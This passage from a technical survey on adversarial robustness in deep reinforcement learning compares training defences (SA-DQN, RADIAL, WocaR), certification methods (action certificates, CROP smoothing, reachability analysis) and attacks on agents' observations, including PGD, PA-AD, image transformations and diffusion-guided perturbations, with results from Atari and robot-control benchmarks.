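| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

RADIAL-DQN keeps more than half of its RoadRunner score under untargeted PGD at five times the perturbation size used in training, while SA-DQN keeps 7%. But untargeted PGD is a weak test, since an A3C agent with no robust training also kept its full 21 points in Pong at 3/255. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent's pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values and so absorb many small changes. When they used bounds to pick the worst action that an attack at 1/255 might cause, the same agent lost every point.

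### WocaR's estimate of long-term damage

SA-DQN and RADIAL make it harder for an attack to change an agent's action, but they don't train the agent to avoid dangerous routes. In an example from Liang and colleagues, an agent can walk home on a path far from a bomb or on one right beside it, where even a very small deviation is fatal.

Bounds on an agent's actions guarantee less when the actions are continuous. If the bounds prove that no attack within the perturbation budget can change an Atari agent's chosen action at any step, such an attack can't affect its play. An attack can nearly always change a robot's torques slightly, so the robot's safety also depends on how much room for error its route leaves.

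WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, estimates the long-term damage directly. Let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that some observation in B(s) could make the agent take. The worst-attack value then satisfies

Q_worst(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_worst(s′, a′) ].

The agent takes action a now, and from the next state onwards the adversary always causes the most harmful action it can. For a fixed policy that picks one action per observation, this gives the same worst case as searching over false observations, but the search is much smaller. In Pong, it covers at most six actions instead of an enormous number of possible screens. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges, as it does in the equation for Ṽ.

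WocaR trains a separate network, the *worst-attack critic*, to satisfy this equation, using experience the agent has already collected. WocaR uses bounds to find A_adv. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, an action belongs to A_adv when its upper limit exceeds the lower limit of every other action. In the small network at ε = 0.1, B's upper limit of 1.7 exceeds A's lower limit of 1.6, so WocaR treats B as an action that an attack could cause. At ε = 0.05, it correctly rules B out.

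Wrongly including an action can have a large effect, because the equation carries the error forward through time. In the earlier example, the agent earns 1 per step until it chooses a fatal action, with γ = 0.99. The safe action has a worst-attack value of 100 if the bounds rule out the fatal action everywhere, but only 1 if they are slightly too loose to do so, because the estimate then assumes that the agent will die at the next step. The agent may then give up a good route to avoid an attack that can't happen. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest tighter relaxations as a way to improve the method.

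For robots, the bounds give a separate range for each torque, and WocaR uses 50 steps of gradient descent to search those ranges for the worst combination. Some combinations may be impossible. For example, if the two hidden units of the small network were torques, each could fall to 0.8, but not both at once, because their sum is always at least 1.8.

With exact calculations, a set A_adv that is too large makes the estimate too low, which errs on the safe side. In practice the critic is a neural network fitted to samples, so its estimate can also be too high. The paper is inconsistent about how the ranges were computed in the robot experiments. Its algorithm uses IBP, but according to the notes on the experiments, PGD was used. PGD would make the ranges too narrow, so the estimate could miss real dangers.

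WocaR-PPO adds a weighted worst-attack value to PPO's usual measure of how good an action was. This encourages the agent to take the route away from the bomb. WocaR-DQN learns its action values from a blend of ordinary and worst-attack values. Both versions keep SA's smoothness penalty but apply it more strongly in states where the choice of action matters. For DQN, the weight of a state is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values. In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle. Adding the same state weighting to SA-PPO also made it more robust.

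### Results under stronger attacks

Liang and colleagues tested all three DQN methods against PGD, one-step MinBest and PA-AD, the learned adversary that plans ahead. The table shows the RoadRunner results.

| Attack | Budget | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44,638 | 44,675 | 44,156 |
| PGD | 1/255 | 43,970 | 44,605 | 44,079 |
| MinBest | 1/255 | 39,736 | 38,060 | 40,758 |
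| PA-AD | 1/255 | 38,432 | 36,310 | 38,954 |
| PGD | 3/255 | 20,678 | 38,576 | 38,720 |
| MinBest | 3/255 | 4,214 | 8,476 | 10,545 |
| PA-AD | 3/255 | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 |

At 3/255, RADIAL-DQN scores almost twice as high as SA-DQN under PGD but much lower under PA-AD. Testing with PGD alone would also have made RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN look equally robust. All three agents lose most of their reward under the strongest attack, and WocaR-DQN does best, keeping 19% of its natural score.

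These collapses happen outside the 1/255 budget that SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN normally train with. Bounds computed for that budget don't cover a perturbation three times as large, just as IBP certifies the small network at ε = 0.05 but not at 0.1. The paper doesn't state WocaR-DQN's training budget. If it was larger than 1/255, the comparison at 3/255 would favour WocaR. At 1/255, all three agents keep at least 81% of their score under PA-AD, and WocaR's lead over RADIAL is 7%, whereas the 539% advantage that Liang and colleagues report for RoadRunner is at 3/255.

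The MinBest results suggest that PGD was a flawed test of these agents. PGD was the stronger attack on the undefended agent, leaving a score of 0 at 3/255 compared with 2,985 under MinBest, but one-step MinBest did far more damage to the defended agents. The PGD step size may have been unsuitable, or training may have made the gradients misleading.

In the other three games, WocaR-DQN also had the highest scores under PA-AD at 3/255. Its lead was clearest in BankHeist, where it scored 754, compared with 508 for RADIAL-DQN and 489 for SA-DQN. An A2C version of WocaR also beat PA-ATLA in BankHeist, by 879 to 757, without training an adversary.

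One of the Freeway results is hard to reconcile with earlier work. Zhang and colleagues used bounds to prove that no perturbation of 1/255 could change any move their SA-DQN agent made in its test games, so an attack within that budget can't lower such an agent's score. But Liang and colleagues report that PA-AD at 1/255 cut an SA-DQN agent's score from 30.0 to 20.1. They trained their own agents, which may have been less robust than the original. Otherwise the attack must have exceeded its budget. The PA-AD figures for Atari should be treated with some caution until someone computes bounds for the agents whose scores fell under PA-AD.

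The methods differ more on the robot tasks. Each cell gives the natural reward and the lowest average reward under random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD.

| Task | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 / 856 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
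| Ant | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

SA-PPO's results on Ant show how little a smoothness penalty can guarantee. The agent earned 4,662 under MAD, slightly more than its natural reward, which is unsurprising because the penalty limits exactly what MAD tries to increase. Under PA-AD it earned −1,296. That adversary could cause only small changes in the torques, but it optimized their combined effect over the episode.

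WocaR-PPO's lowest rewards are higher than PA-ATLA's on all four tasks, though only by 178 points on Ant and 429 on HalfCheetah. The comparison with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO is less clear because, according to the notes on the experiments, WocaR-PPO used a recurrent LSTM network. Memory alone raised the lowest reward of ATLA agents on every task, so part of WocaR-PPO's lead over methods without memory may come from its network rather than its bounds.

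### States that training never checked

A low bound-based loss at the end of training doesn't prove that the agent is safe. The loss covers only the states in the training batches, and a bound computed for one state doesn't apply to states outside its perturbation set. The bounds also depend on the network's weights, which change with every update, so a state verified early in training may fail verification later. The loss is also an average, so it can be low while some states remain unsafe. If 99.9% of states are safe, a 1,000-step Hopper episode still contains, on average, one that is not.

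Oikarinen and colleagues do not call these methods "certified defences" because the methods provide no certificates on unseen data. This problem is more serious for agents than for image classifiers, because an attack can influence which states come next. SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO collect their training experience without an attack. If an adversary then makes a robot stumble, the robot may enter positions it rarely encountered in training, where little has kept the network's intervals narrow.

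Robustness can carry over to new states in practice. Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of three ProcGen games and tested them on the full range of levels. In Fruitbot, PGD at 5/255 reduced an ordinary agent's test score from 26.1 to 8.5, but RADIAL-PPO's only from 26.1 to 25.8. This result is encouraging, but it covers only a fairly weak attack and levels that the same program generated. Proving anything about the finished agent requires computing new bounds with its final weights.

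### Methods since 2024

The Bellman infinity-error method of Li and colleagues (2024), which later work extended to PPO, changes what the agent learns instead of adding a smoothness penalty. The Bellman error is the difference between Q(s, a) and its target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Standard Q-learning reduces the average squared error, whereas this method reduces the infinity-error, the largest error over all states and actions,

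max over s and a of | E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ] − Q(s, a) |.

No program can check every state of an Atari game, so any practical version has to work with sampled states and the observations around them, and bounds could help with this. Suppose the target for action A in the small network is 2. At ε = 0.1, the true range of A's Q-value is 1.8 to 2.2, so the largest error is 0.2, while IBP's range of 1.6 to 2.4 gives an upper limit of 0.4. Reducing this error pulls A's value towards 2 for every perturbed observation. RADIAL only keeps A sufficiently far above B, and SA-DQN can push both values away from their targets.

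The method relies on Li and colleagues' assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes which action is truly best. Where this assumption fails, such as beside the bomb, an accurate Q-function isn't enough, because the agent can't determine from the observation which of two nearby positions it is in.

Venkatesh and colleagues examined belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which uses worst cases in a different way. The agent keeps a list of the possible true states consistent with what it has seen and done so far. It finds each action's lowest Q-value over that list and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. The original method applies this rule both when computing learning targets and when the trained agent acts. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained agents with and without pessimistic targets and tested each learned Q-function with and without the pessimistic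 rule for choosing actions.

Most of the protection came from the rule for choosing actions. Pessimistic targets added a smaller gain on a simple grid world and no measurable gain on a continuous version of it. To apply the rule, the agent has to search the list at every decision, and on the simple grid the rule made it too cautious when nobody attacked. These tasks are tiny compared with Atari games, and WocaR's targets are based on the worst action rather than the worst state. But a trained WocaR agent acts without any such search, so the result raises the question of how much its pessimistic critic contributes.

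The evidence conflicts on how much of WocaR-PPO's improvement comes from its worst-attack critic. Liang and colleagues credit the critic with most of it, because WocaR-PPO did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA when all three were trained without a smoothness penalty. Andam and colleagues also left out the penalty, but in their tests WocaR-PPO's lowest reward was below those of both ATLA and PA-ATLA on all three tasks. They used a larger attack search and a network without memory, either of which could account for the difference.

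## Certifying a trained policy

A certificate for a trained agent can concern a single action, a return, or safety. An action certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the agent's action in a particular state. A return certificate proves that the agent's total reward won't fall below a stated number. A safety certificate proves that the closed loop of agent and environment never reaches a dangerous state, such as a collision.

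Stronger guarantees require the developer to know more about the environment. Certifying an action takes only the network's weights and the true observation. Certifying a return also requires knowing what follows each action the adversary might cause, so the developer needs a simulator that can be run many times, and some methods require that simulator to be deterministic. Proving that the policy keeps the system safe from a whole range of starting positions requires the equations that govern the environment, because simulated runs cannot cover every position.

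### The share of actions that cannot change

The *action certification rate* is the share of steps in a run where verified bounds prove that every observation in B(s) leads to the same action. A tester runs the agent, computes bounds at each state it visits, and counts the steps that pass.

Zhang and colleagues measured the rate for their DQN agents at a budget of 1/255. SA-DQN agents trained with verified bounds reached 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The rate was 0% in all four games for ordinary agents, adversarially trained agents and SA-DQN agents whose penalty was computed with PGD.

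A certification rate of 0 mostly means that the bounds are too loose because the network wasn't trained to tighten them. Attacks on such a network can still fail, as they did against the PGD-trained SA-DQN agent, which kept its full Pong score. Since the tightness of the bounds depends on training, a developer who wants certificates has to plan for them before training starts.

A high rate also doesn't mean that the agent plays well, since an agent that ignores the screen has a rate of 100%. The rate is of little use for robots, because almost any perturbation changes a torque slightly. For robots, Zhang and colleagues instead computed an upper limit on how much a perturbation can change the action. The limits for SA-DDPG were a few times smaller than those for the other DDPG agents on all five tasks. Turning such a limit into a guaranteed return requires knowing how a slightly wrong torque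 affects the robot. Zhang and colleagues consider this feasible only for very simple tasks such as balancing a pole.

### From certified actions to a return

In a deterministic game, certifying every step of a run also guarantees the run's return. Zhang and colleagues could claim this guarantee for their Pong test games, but only for the starting conditions they tested, because a different start leads to other states.

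A single uncertified step breaks this proof. The agent may take a different action there and reach states that the original run never visited, each of which needs its own bounds. If n steps are uncertified and each allows m actions, there are mⁿ runs to check. Ten such steps with three possible actions each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. The SA-MDP paper reverses the base and exponent, printing nᵐ, which would give only 1,000. At a certification rate of 60%, a run of 1,000 decisions has 400 uncertified ones, and with just two possible actions at each, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ runs, a number with 121 digits. These counts assume that every run has as many uncertified steps as the original, but a run that branches off may have more.

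Oikarinen and colleagues call the lowest total over all these runs the *absolute worst-case reward*. The bounds include every action an attack could cause, and may include some that no attack could. So if both the agent and the game are deterministic, the absolute worst-case reward is never above the true worst case. Nobody can compute the absolute worst-case reward for a full game with many uncertified steps.

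The *greedy worst-case reward* is computed from only one run. At each step, the program uses bounds to list the actions an attack might cause, then takes the one with the lowest Q-value or, for an A3C agent, the lowest probability. Computation time grows linearly with the length of the game.

The greedy figure is an estimate, not a bound, and it can be too high or too low. Like other short-sighted attacks, the greedy choice may miss a sequence of actions that leads to a lower total reward, which makes the estimate too high. Loose bounds make it too low by allowing actions that no perturbation could cause.

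Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two figures on a task short enough for a full search, scoring the first point in Freeway within 80 frames. At three of the five budgets they tried, the figures agreed in every game. At the other two, the greedy figure was too high in 3 of 40 games. These results are encouraging, but full games last much longer, so early mistakes have more time to affect the result.

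The next table shows their results at a budget of 1/255, averaged over 20 games.

| Game | Agent | Reward under PGD | Actions certified | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C, undefended | 21 | 0% | −21 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 100% | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 89.4% | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 100% | 30.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.4 | 99.8% | 33.3 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237 | 97.6% | 1,197 |
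| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 98.1% | 1,345 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 44,300 | 60.2% | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,445 | 99.4% | 45,770 |

In RoadRunner, the SA-DQN agent looks safe under PGD and most of its actions are certified, yet its greedy worst case is 0. Either PGD missed a far stronger attack, or the bounds allowed actions that no attack can cause. Liang and colleagues' SA-DQN agent scored 38,432 points under PA-AD at the same budget. The worst case for such agents could be anywhere between 0 and roughly that score.

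The undefended A3C agent wins every Pong point under PGD at 1/255 but loses every point in the greedy test. None of its actions are certified, and the bounds are probably so loose that they allow almost any move. If so, the greedy test effectively makes the agent play its least preferred move in every frame, which would lose whether or not a real attack could force those moves. The greedy result means that the score of 21 under PGD is no assurance of robustness, but it doesn't prove that an attack at 1/255 can beat the agent. At 5/255, PGD alone reduced the same agent's score to −17.9.

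The certification rate predicts these outcomes poorly. About a tenth of RADIAL-DQN's actions in Pong are uncertified, yet it still wins every point in the greedy test. RADIAL's loss allows swaps between actions of nearly equal value, so the uncertified steps may be mostly harmless. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN's greedy score is slightly above its natural reward of 44,495. A true worst-case score can't exceed the natural reward, but the difference is within the sampling error.

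### Choosing actions by their guaranteed value

Bounds can also help an agent choose actions. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use them this way in a trained DQN agent without retraining it. The method assumes that the true state lies within ε of the observation ŝ, which may be false. For each action, it computes a lower bound on the Q-value over all states within ε of ŝ, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower bound.

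In the small network from the previous section, action A is worth 2 and action B 1.7 at the observation (1, 0), so an ordinary agent takes A. With ε = 0.2, A could be worth as little as 1.6, so the cautious agent takes B, giving up 0.3 for a guaranteed 1.7. With ε = 0.1, A can't fall below 1.8 and remains the better choice. But interval bound propagation would put A's lower limit at 1.6 and wrongly make the agent switch to B. Lütjens and colleagues use a tighter relaxation, which makes such mistakes less likely.

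One test of the method used a simulated vehicle that has to pass a pedestrian. The agent chooses among 11 headings and earns 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. Under noise or a one-step gradient attack on the pedestrian's position, a larger ε in the check led to fewer collisions. But once ε exceeded about 0.1, the reward dropped sharply because the agent ran away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal. In a pole-balancing task with no adversary, random noise lowered an ordinary agent's reward from 199 to 141, and the check with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180.

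An ordinary pass through the vehicle's network took about 1 millisecond, and a pass that computed bounds took about 2. A complete decision took about 20 milliseconds because the program handled the 11 actions one after another. Running them in parallel would shorten that time. The network had only two layers of 64 units, but Lütjens and colleagues expect the running time to grow in proportion to network size.

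The guarantee covers the network's output, not the reward the agent will receive. If the network overestimates an action in every state near ŝ, the lower limit is also too high. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has found the correct Q-function, and they partly attribute the vehicle's flight from the pedestrian to states it rarely visited in training. Even a correct Q-function predicts the return only if the agent observes its state accurately from the next step onwards. The method therefore doesn't certify a return against an adversary that attacks throughout the episode.

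In a later version, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) add a certificate of how good the chosen action is. The certificate uses bounds on the actions' values, so the agent doesn't need to know the true state or the best action. In the small network with ε = 0.2, B is worth 1.7 and A at most 2.4, so choosing B gives up at most 0.7 according to the network's own values.

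### Averaging over random noise

Interval bounds get looser with every layer. *Randomised smoothing*, another method from image classification, avoids this by using only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many copies of the observation, each with different Gaussian noise added, and averages the results. A small shift in the observation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the average can change only slightly, even where the network's own output changes sharply.

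Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply this to agents that learn Q-values. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and rescale the averaged Q-values so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. If the best action then has the value q₁ and the runner-up q₂, the smoothed agent's action can't change for any perturbation of length up to

r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, the radius is 0.042. More noise increases the radius if the gap between the values stays the same, but it also blurs the observation and narrows the gap.

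This length is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the radius isn't comparable with the budgets used so far. Wu and colleagues found that noise levels σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited nearly all their Pong agents. At σ = 0.03, even rescaled values of 0.9999 and 0.0001 give a radius of only about 0.11. That certificate covers a change of 0.11 to a single pixel, but not a change of one grey level (1/255) to all 28,224 of the agent's input numbers, which has an ℓ2 length of about 0.66.

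The certificate applies to the smoothed agent, so the developer has to deploy that agent and average over many noisy copies at every decision. These averages are estimates, and the proof has to allow for sampling error, which makes an agent very slow to certify when its best actions are nearly tied. If the best two actions differ by 2% of the possible range, certifying any radius at all with 95% confidence in each estimate takes about 15,000 samples per decision. Having 95% confidence in all the certificates of a 1,000-step run together takes about 53,000 per decision.

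To certify a return, CROP can smooth the whole run. The deployed agent then adds noise to each observation only once, so it needs one network pass per decision. The tester plays many noisy runs without an attacker and sorts their returns. If the adversary may add a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε at each of H steps, the p-th percentile of the return under attack is at least as high as the percentile p′ of the noisy runs, where

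p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H / σ ).

The table applies this formula to the median return, with σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. The third column gives the fewest runs needed to state a bound with 95% confidence. With that many runs, the bound is the lowest return among them.

| Steps per run | Percentile of noisy runs that bounds the median | Runs needed | Simulator steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 18 | 1,800 |
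| 400 | 2.3 | 130 | 52,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | about 3,800 | 3.8 million |

For runs as long as a Hopper episode, this minimum is nearly twice the 2 million steps that Zhang and colleagues used to train PPO on Hopper. The guarantee also doesn't cover the worse half of the runs. CROP also bounds the average return, but much more loosely. In the 100-step case, this bound subtracts about 80% of the range of possible returns. In the 400-step case, it subtracts about 160%, which leaves no guarantee.

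The proof treats the perturbations in a run as one long list fixed in advance. An SA-MDP adversary chooses each perturbation after seeing the current state, which already depends on the earlier noise. Kumar, Levine and Feizi dealt with such adversaries in 2021. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* describes their proof as reducing any adversary with a fixed total budget to one that uses its whole budget at the first step. The reduction makes it possible to compute a bound that holds in any environment, but it doesn't imply that altering the first frame of a real Pong game is the worst attack.

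In a deterministic game, CROP can also search the tree of possible runs, much as the absolute worst-case reward does. Smoothing provides a separate radius for each alternative action, which determines the budget at which each new branch opens. The search starts with the unattacked run and raises the budget step by step, exploring the new branches and recording the lowest return. To save time, it merges branches that reach the same state and drops any branch whose reward so far already matches the lowest total found. Dropping these branches is valid only if later rewards can't be negative.

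Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods. In Freeway, RADIAL agents had the largest radius at every noise level, and raising the noise level barely improved the certificates of ordinary or adversarially trained agents. In Pong, SA-DQN trained with bounds did best, but the tree search gave a useful guarantee only for small noise levels and a narrow range of budgets. The radius also rose and fell regularly during a Pong game, so the agent was easier to mislead at some points in a rally than at others.

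No PGD attack in these tests pushed the reward below a certified value. For several Freeway agents, the certified value and the reward under PGD were equal over a wide range of budgets, so the worst-case reward was known exactly. In other cases, agents with the same reward under PGD had very different certified values.

### Certificates for cautious users

An average return can hide rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, from September 2026, therefore certifies a risk-averse measure of the return G,

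(1/β) · log E[ exp(βG) ], with β below 0.

For small β this is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so when β is negative, unpredictability in the returns lowers the value. With β = −0.2, an agent that always earns 5 has a risk-averse value of 5, while an agent that earns 10 or 0 with equal probability has the same mean but a risk-averse value of about 2.8.

The method builds on Kumar and colleagues' work and on a later method by Mu and colleagues, which certifies average returns:

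1. The smoothed agent plays many noisy runs without an attacker.
2. A formula limits how far an attack within the budget can shift the probabilities of those runs.
3. The program finds the worst shift within that limit. This looks like a search over endless distributions, but an equivalent problem has only two unknowns.
4. A correction for sampling error makes the result a valid lower bound with 99% confidence.

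The budget ε limits the total perturbation over an entire episode, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 spread evenly over 400 steps allows only 0.01 per step. If ε instead limits the sum of the absolute changes, an attack can shift at most a share 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 of the probability. The paper's moon-landing test uses noise of σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1. The share is 38% at ε = 0.05 and 95% at ε = 0.2, where the bound allows for nearly every run ending in the worst way. The formula therefore cannot usefully certify most of the tested range. The pole-balancing test uses σ = 0.2, so the same shares occur at budgets of 0.2 and 0.8, but the agent must balance the pole with much noisier readings.

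Step 2 assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. The paper's justification, that an early perturbation affects everything that follows, is insufficient because a later one might do more harm. Kumar and colleagues' reduction is a better reason to accept the assumption for ℓ2 budgets.

Agents trained to be risk-averse generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained on the average return, especially at larger budgets. This was true even when the bounds were on the average return. On the moon-landing task, the bounds improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8.

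A machine-maintenance task suggests why caution can help. The machine wears out through ten stages, and maintenance costs 2 before the last stage and 5 once the machine reaches it. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a somewhat inaccurate wear reading is less likely to delay the repair until the machine has failed. An agent that is too cautious, however, wastes money on repairs. The improvement comes from a safer policy rather than a smoother network, so it addresses the weakness that smoothness penalties do not.

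### Proving that the closed loop stays safe

A safety proof has to cover every starting position in some range, every perturbation within the budget, and every later step. *Reachability analysis* does this by tracking a whole set of states at once. It bounds the actions the network could output for any state in the set, uses the equations of motion to find all the states that could follow, and repeats this from the new set. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the controlled system is safe for the number of steps computed.

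A simple example is a vehicle that should stay in the middle of a lane. Its position x is the distance from the middle, and the observed position x̂ may be wrong by up to 0.1. Each action u changes the position to x + u, and the policy steers halfway back by choosing u = −0.5x̂. If the vehicle starts within 1 of the middle, it is within 0.55 after one step and within 0.325 after two, and in the long run it stays within about 0.1.

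A program that bounds the position and the action separately has to allow for a vehicle on the far right that steers further right, although the policy never does this. Its limit on the distance grows from 1 to 1.55 after one step, 2.38 after two and about 63 after ten. If the lane's edge is at a distance of 2, the program fails to prove safety at the second step, although the vehicle is never in danger. IBP loses precision between layers in the same way, but here the loss is repeated at every step of the episode. Useful tools therefore have to track how the action depends on the state.

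With the precise calculation, the developer only has to compute one step to prove that the vehicle stays safe forever. Every position within 1 of the middle leads to a position within 0.55 of it, so the vehicle can never leave the original range.

The hard part of certifying a neural network policy is bounding its action. An exact verifier divides the problem into cases according to whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative. Within each case the network is linear and easy to solve. A network with two layers of 64 units, like the one in the pedestrian test, has up to 2¹²⁸ cases, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Good solvers rule out most of them without examining each one, but the problem is NP-complete, so the running time can still become very long. Lütjens and colleagues considered exact methods too slow for a robot that has to decide in real time. They built on a relaxation that had run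 33 to 14,000 times faster than exact methods on small networks, with bounds within 10% of the exact ones.

A developer checking an agent before deployment has more time than a robot in operation, but reachability analysis has to solve this problem again for every new set of states. It also needs usable equations of motion. These are short for a pole on a cart, but in Hopper the forces change abruptly whenever the foot touches the ground, so one set of states can split into several that the analysis must track separately. For an agent that acts on camera images, the analysis also needs a model of how each position looks on screen, and the proof holds only if that model is accurate.

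## Attacks outside the set used in training

Adversarial training and certificates apply only to observations in the perturbation set B(s). For example, a certificate for one action in Pong at a budget of 1/255, or one grey level, doesn't cover the same image shifted one pixel to the right. If the ball is 100 grey levels brighter than the background, the shift changes some pixels by 100 times the budget, although a person would hardly notice it.

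Raising the budget is a poor solution because a budget of 100/255, which would cover the shift, would also let the adversary erase the ball or paint a second one. Covering the shift without allowing these changes requires a set with a different shape, and some such sets are easy to check. If the image can move by up to two whole pixels in each direction, it has only 25 possible versions, so a tester can run the network on all of them. If the agent chooses the same action for every version, no shift in the set can change its action on that image. Rotation is harder to check because the angle varies continuously.

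An attack outside the set used in training can also require much less information. For example, changing the brightness requires no access to the agent's weights and no new computation for each frame. A dirty lens or a different lamp could also change the brightness unintentionally.

### Brightness, blur and rotation

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents with six changes that don't depend on the policy: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, shifting, perspective, and the artefacts that image compression leaves behind. The ordinary agents used double DQN. The robust agents used RADIAL or the double-DQN version of SA-DQN. Korkmaz measured the damage, averaged over 10 runs, as

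impact = (natural score − score after the change) / (natural score − lowest possible score),

so 0 means no loss and 1 means that the agent lost everything it could.

Very small changes to the image made the ordinary agents play very badly. Rotating the Pong screen by 3 degrees gave an average score of −20.6, and shifting it two pixels along one axis and one along the other gave −21. In BankHeist, the score was 2 after a rotation of 1.4 degrees and 15 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action. That attack doesn't search for the most harmful action or plan ahead, so the comparison doesn't show that rotation is worse than the strongest adversary.

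Korkmaz also argues that the natural changes are harder to see, based on a perceptual distance that compares how an image-recognition network responds to the original and altered images. In Pong, the distance was 0.61 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 0.10 for rotation and 0.04 for blur. In BankHeist, however, blur had a larger distance (0.17) than the attack (0.07).

The robust agents did no better when they faced the same changes in BankHeist and Pong. Across the six changes, two games and three training methods, the impact was at least 0.80 in 35 of 36 cases. In the remaining case, blur in BankHeist, the SA-DQN agent's score fell by 0.3% and the ordinary agent's by 98%. But Korkmaz had taken the strengths of these changes from the experiment on ordinary agents, where they already caused near-total collapse, so the test can hardly show which kind of agent is more robust.

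The claim that ordinary agents are more robust therefore rests on a second experiment, which varied the strength of four of the changes. In the clearest result, brightening the image by adding a constant between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent's. Korkmaz reports that ordinary agents also did better over wide ranges of contrast, rotation and compression.

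The robustness claims for SA-DQN and RADIAL cover only perturbations within a small budget, and a rotated screen is far outside it. This explains why the two methods gave no extra protection against such changes. It doesn't explain why the robust agents did worse than the ordinary agents, which weren't trained for brightness changes either. If the result holds more widely, robust training has a drawback that neither natural reward nor attack reward shows.

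Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail, so agents trained to resist them become more sensitive to changes in other parts of the image's frequency spectrum. This can't be the whole explanation, because the bounds in SA-DQN and RADIAL cover every perturbation within the budget, including those that add no fine detail, such as a uniform brightening by one grey level.

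The brightness result is also hard to reconcile with earlier tests. If the constants are grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the smallest is only about three times the training budget. The SA-DQN and RADIAL agents that Oikarinen and colleagues tested kept nearly all their reward under PGD at 3/255 in both Pong and BankHeist, and that budget allows a uniform shift of three grey levels. Either PGD failed to find a simple perturbation, or Korkmaz's agents were less robust than theirs. Running both tests on the same agents would show which. Until then, the experiments are good evidence that robustness within a pixel budget doesn't carry over to natural changes, and weaker evidence that robust training generally makes agents more fragile.

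Korkmaz also tested whether perturbations transfer from one agent to another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) defines a high-sensitivity direction as one along which a small perturbation greatly reduces the agent's return, while a random perturbation of the same size does not. Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports the impact on SA-DQN agents of directions computed on ordinary agents:

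| Game | Gaussian noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

An attacker can therefore do serious damage without querying the robust agent. Zhang and colleagues had certified that perturbations of up to 1/255 could not change any move of their own SA-DQN agent in Pong, so a total loss in Pong means that the attack used a larger perturbation or that the attacked agent was less robust than theirs.

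### False images that look right

A rotated Pong screen still shows the same game, so a better network could read it correctly. An adversary can do more harm by showing the agent a clean, plausible picture of a different situation, such as the ball near the top of the screen when it is near the bottom. The agent then moves its paddle up, which is the right response to what it sees.

An attack with a pixel budget of 1/255 can't produce such a picture, because it can't move the ball. According to Venkatesh and colleagues, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* found that attacks with a norm budget often fail to change an image's meaning, and it proposes an attack that does. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. It can generate new images that resemble its training data by starting from noise and removing a little at a time.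 An attacker can guide these steps so that the result shows a chosen false situation but still looks like a normal frame of the game.

Smoothness penalties and tighter bounds don't help against diffusion-guided attacks. They keep the agent's action from changing when the image barely changes, but an agent has to respond differently to a ball at the top and a ball at the bottom. Li and colleagues' argument that robustness needn't reduce natural reward doesn't apply either, because it assumes that no perturbation changes the best action, and these attacks are designed to change it.

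### Keeping a belief about the true state

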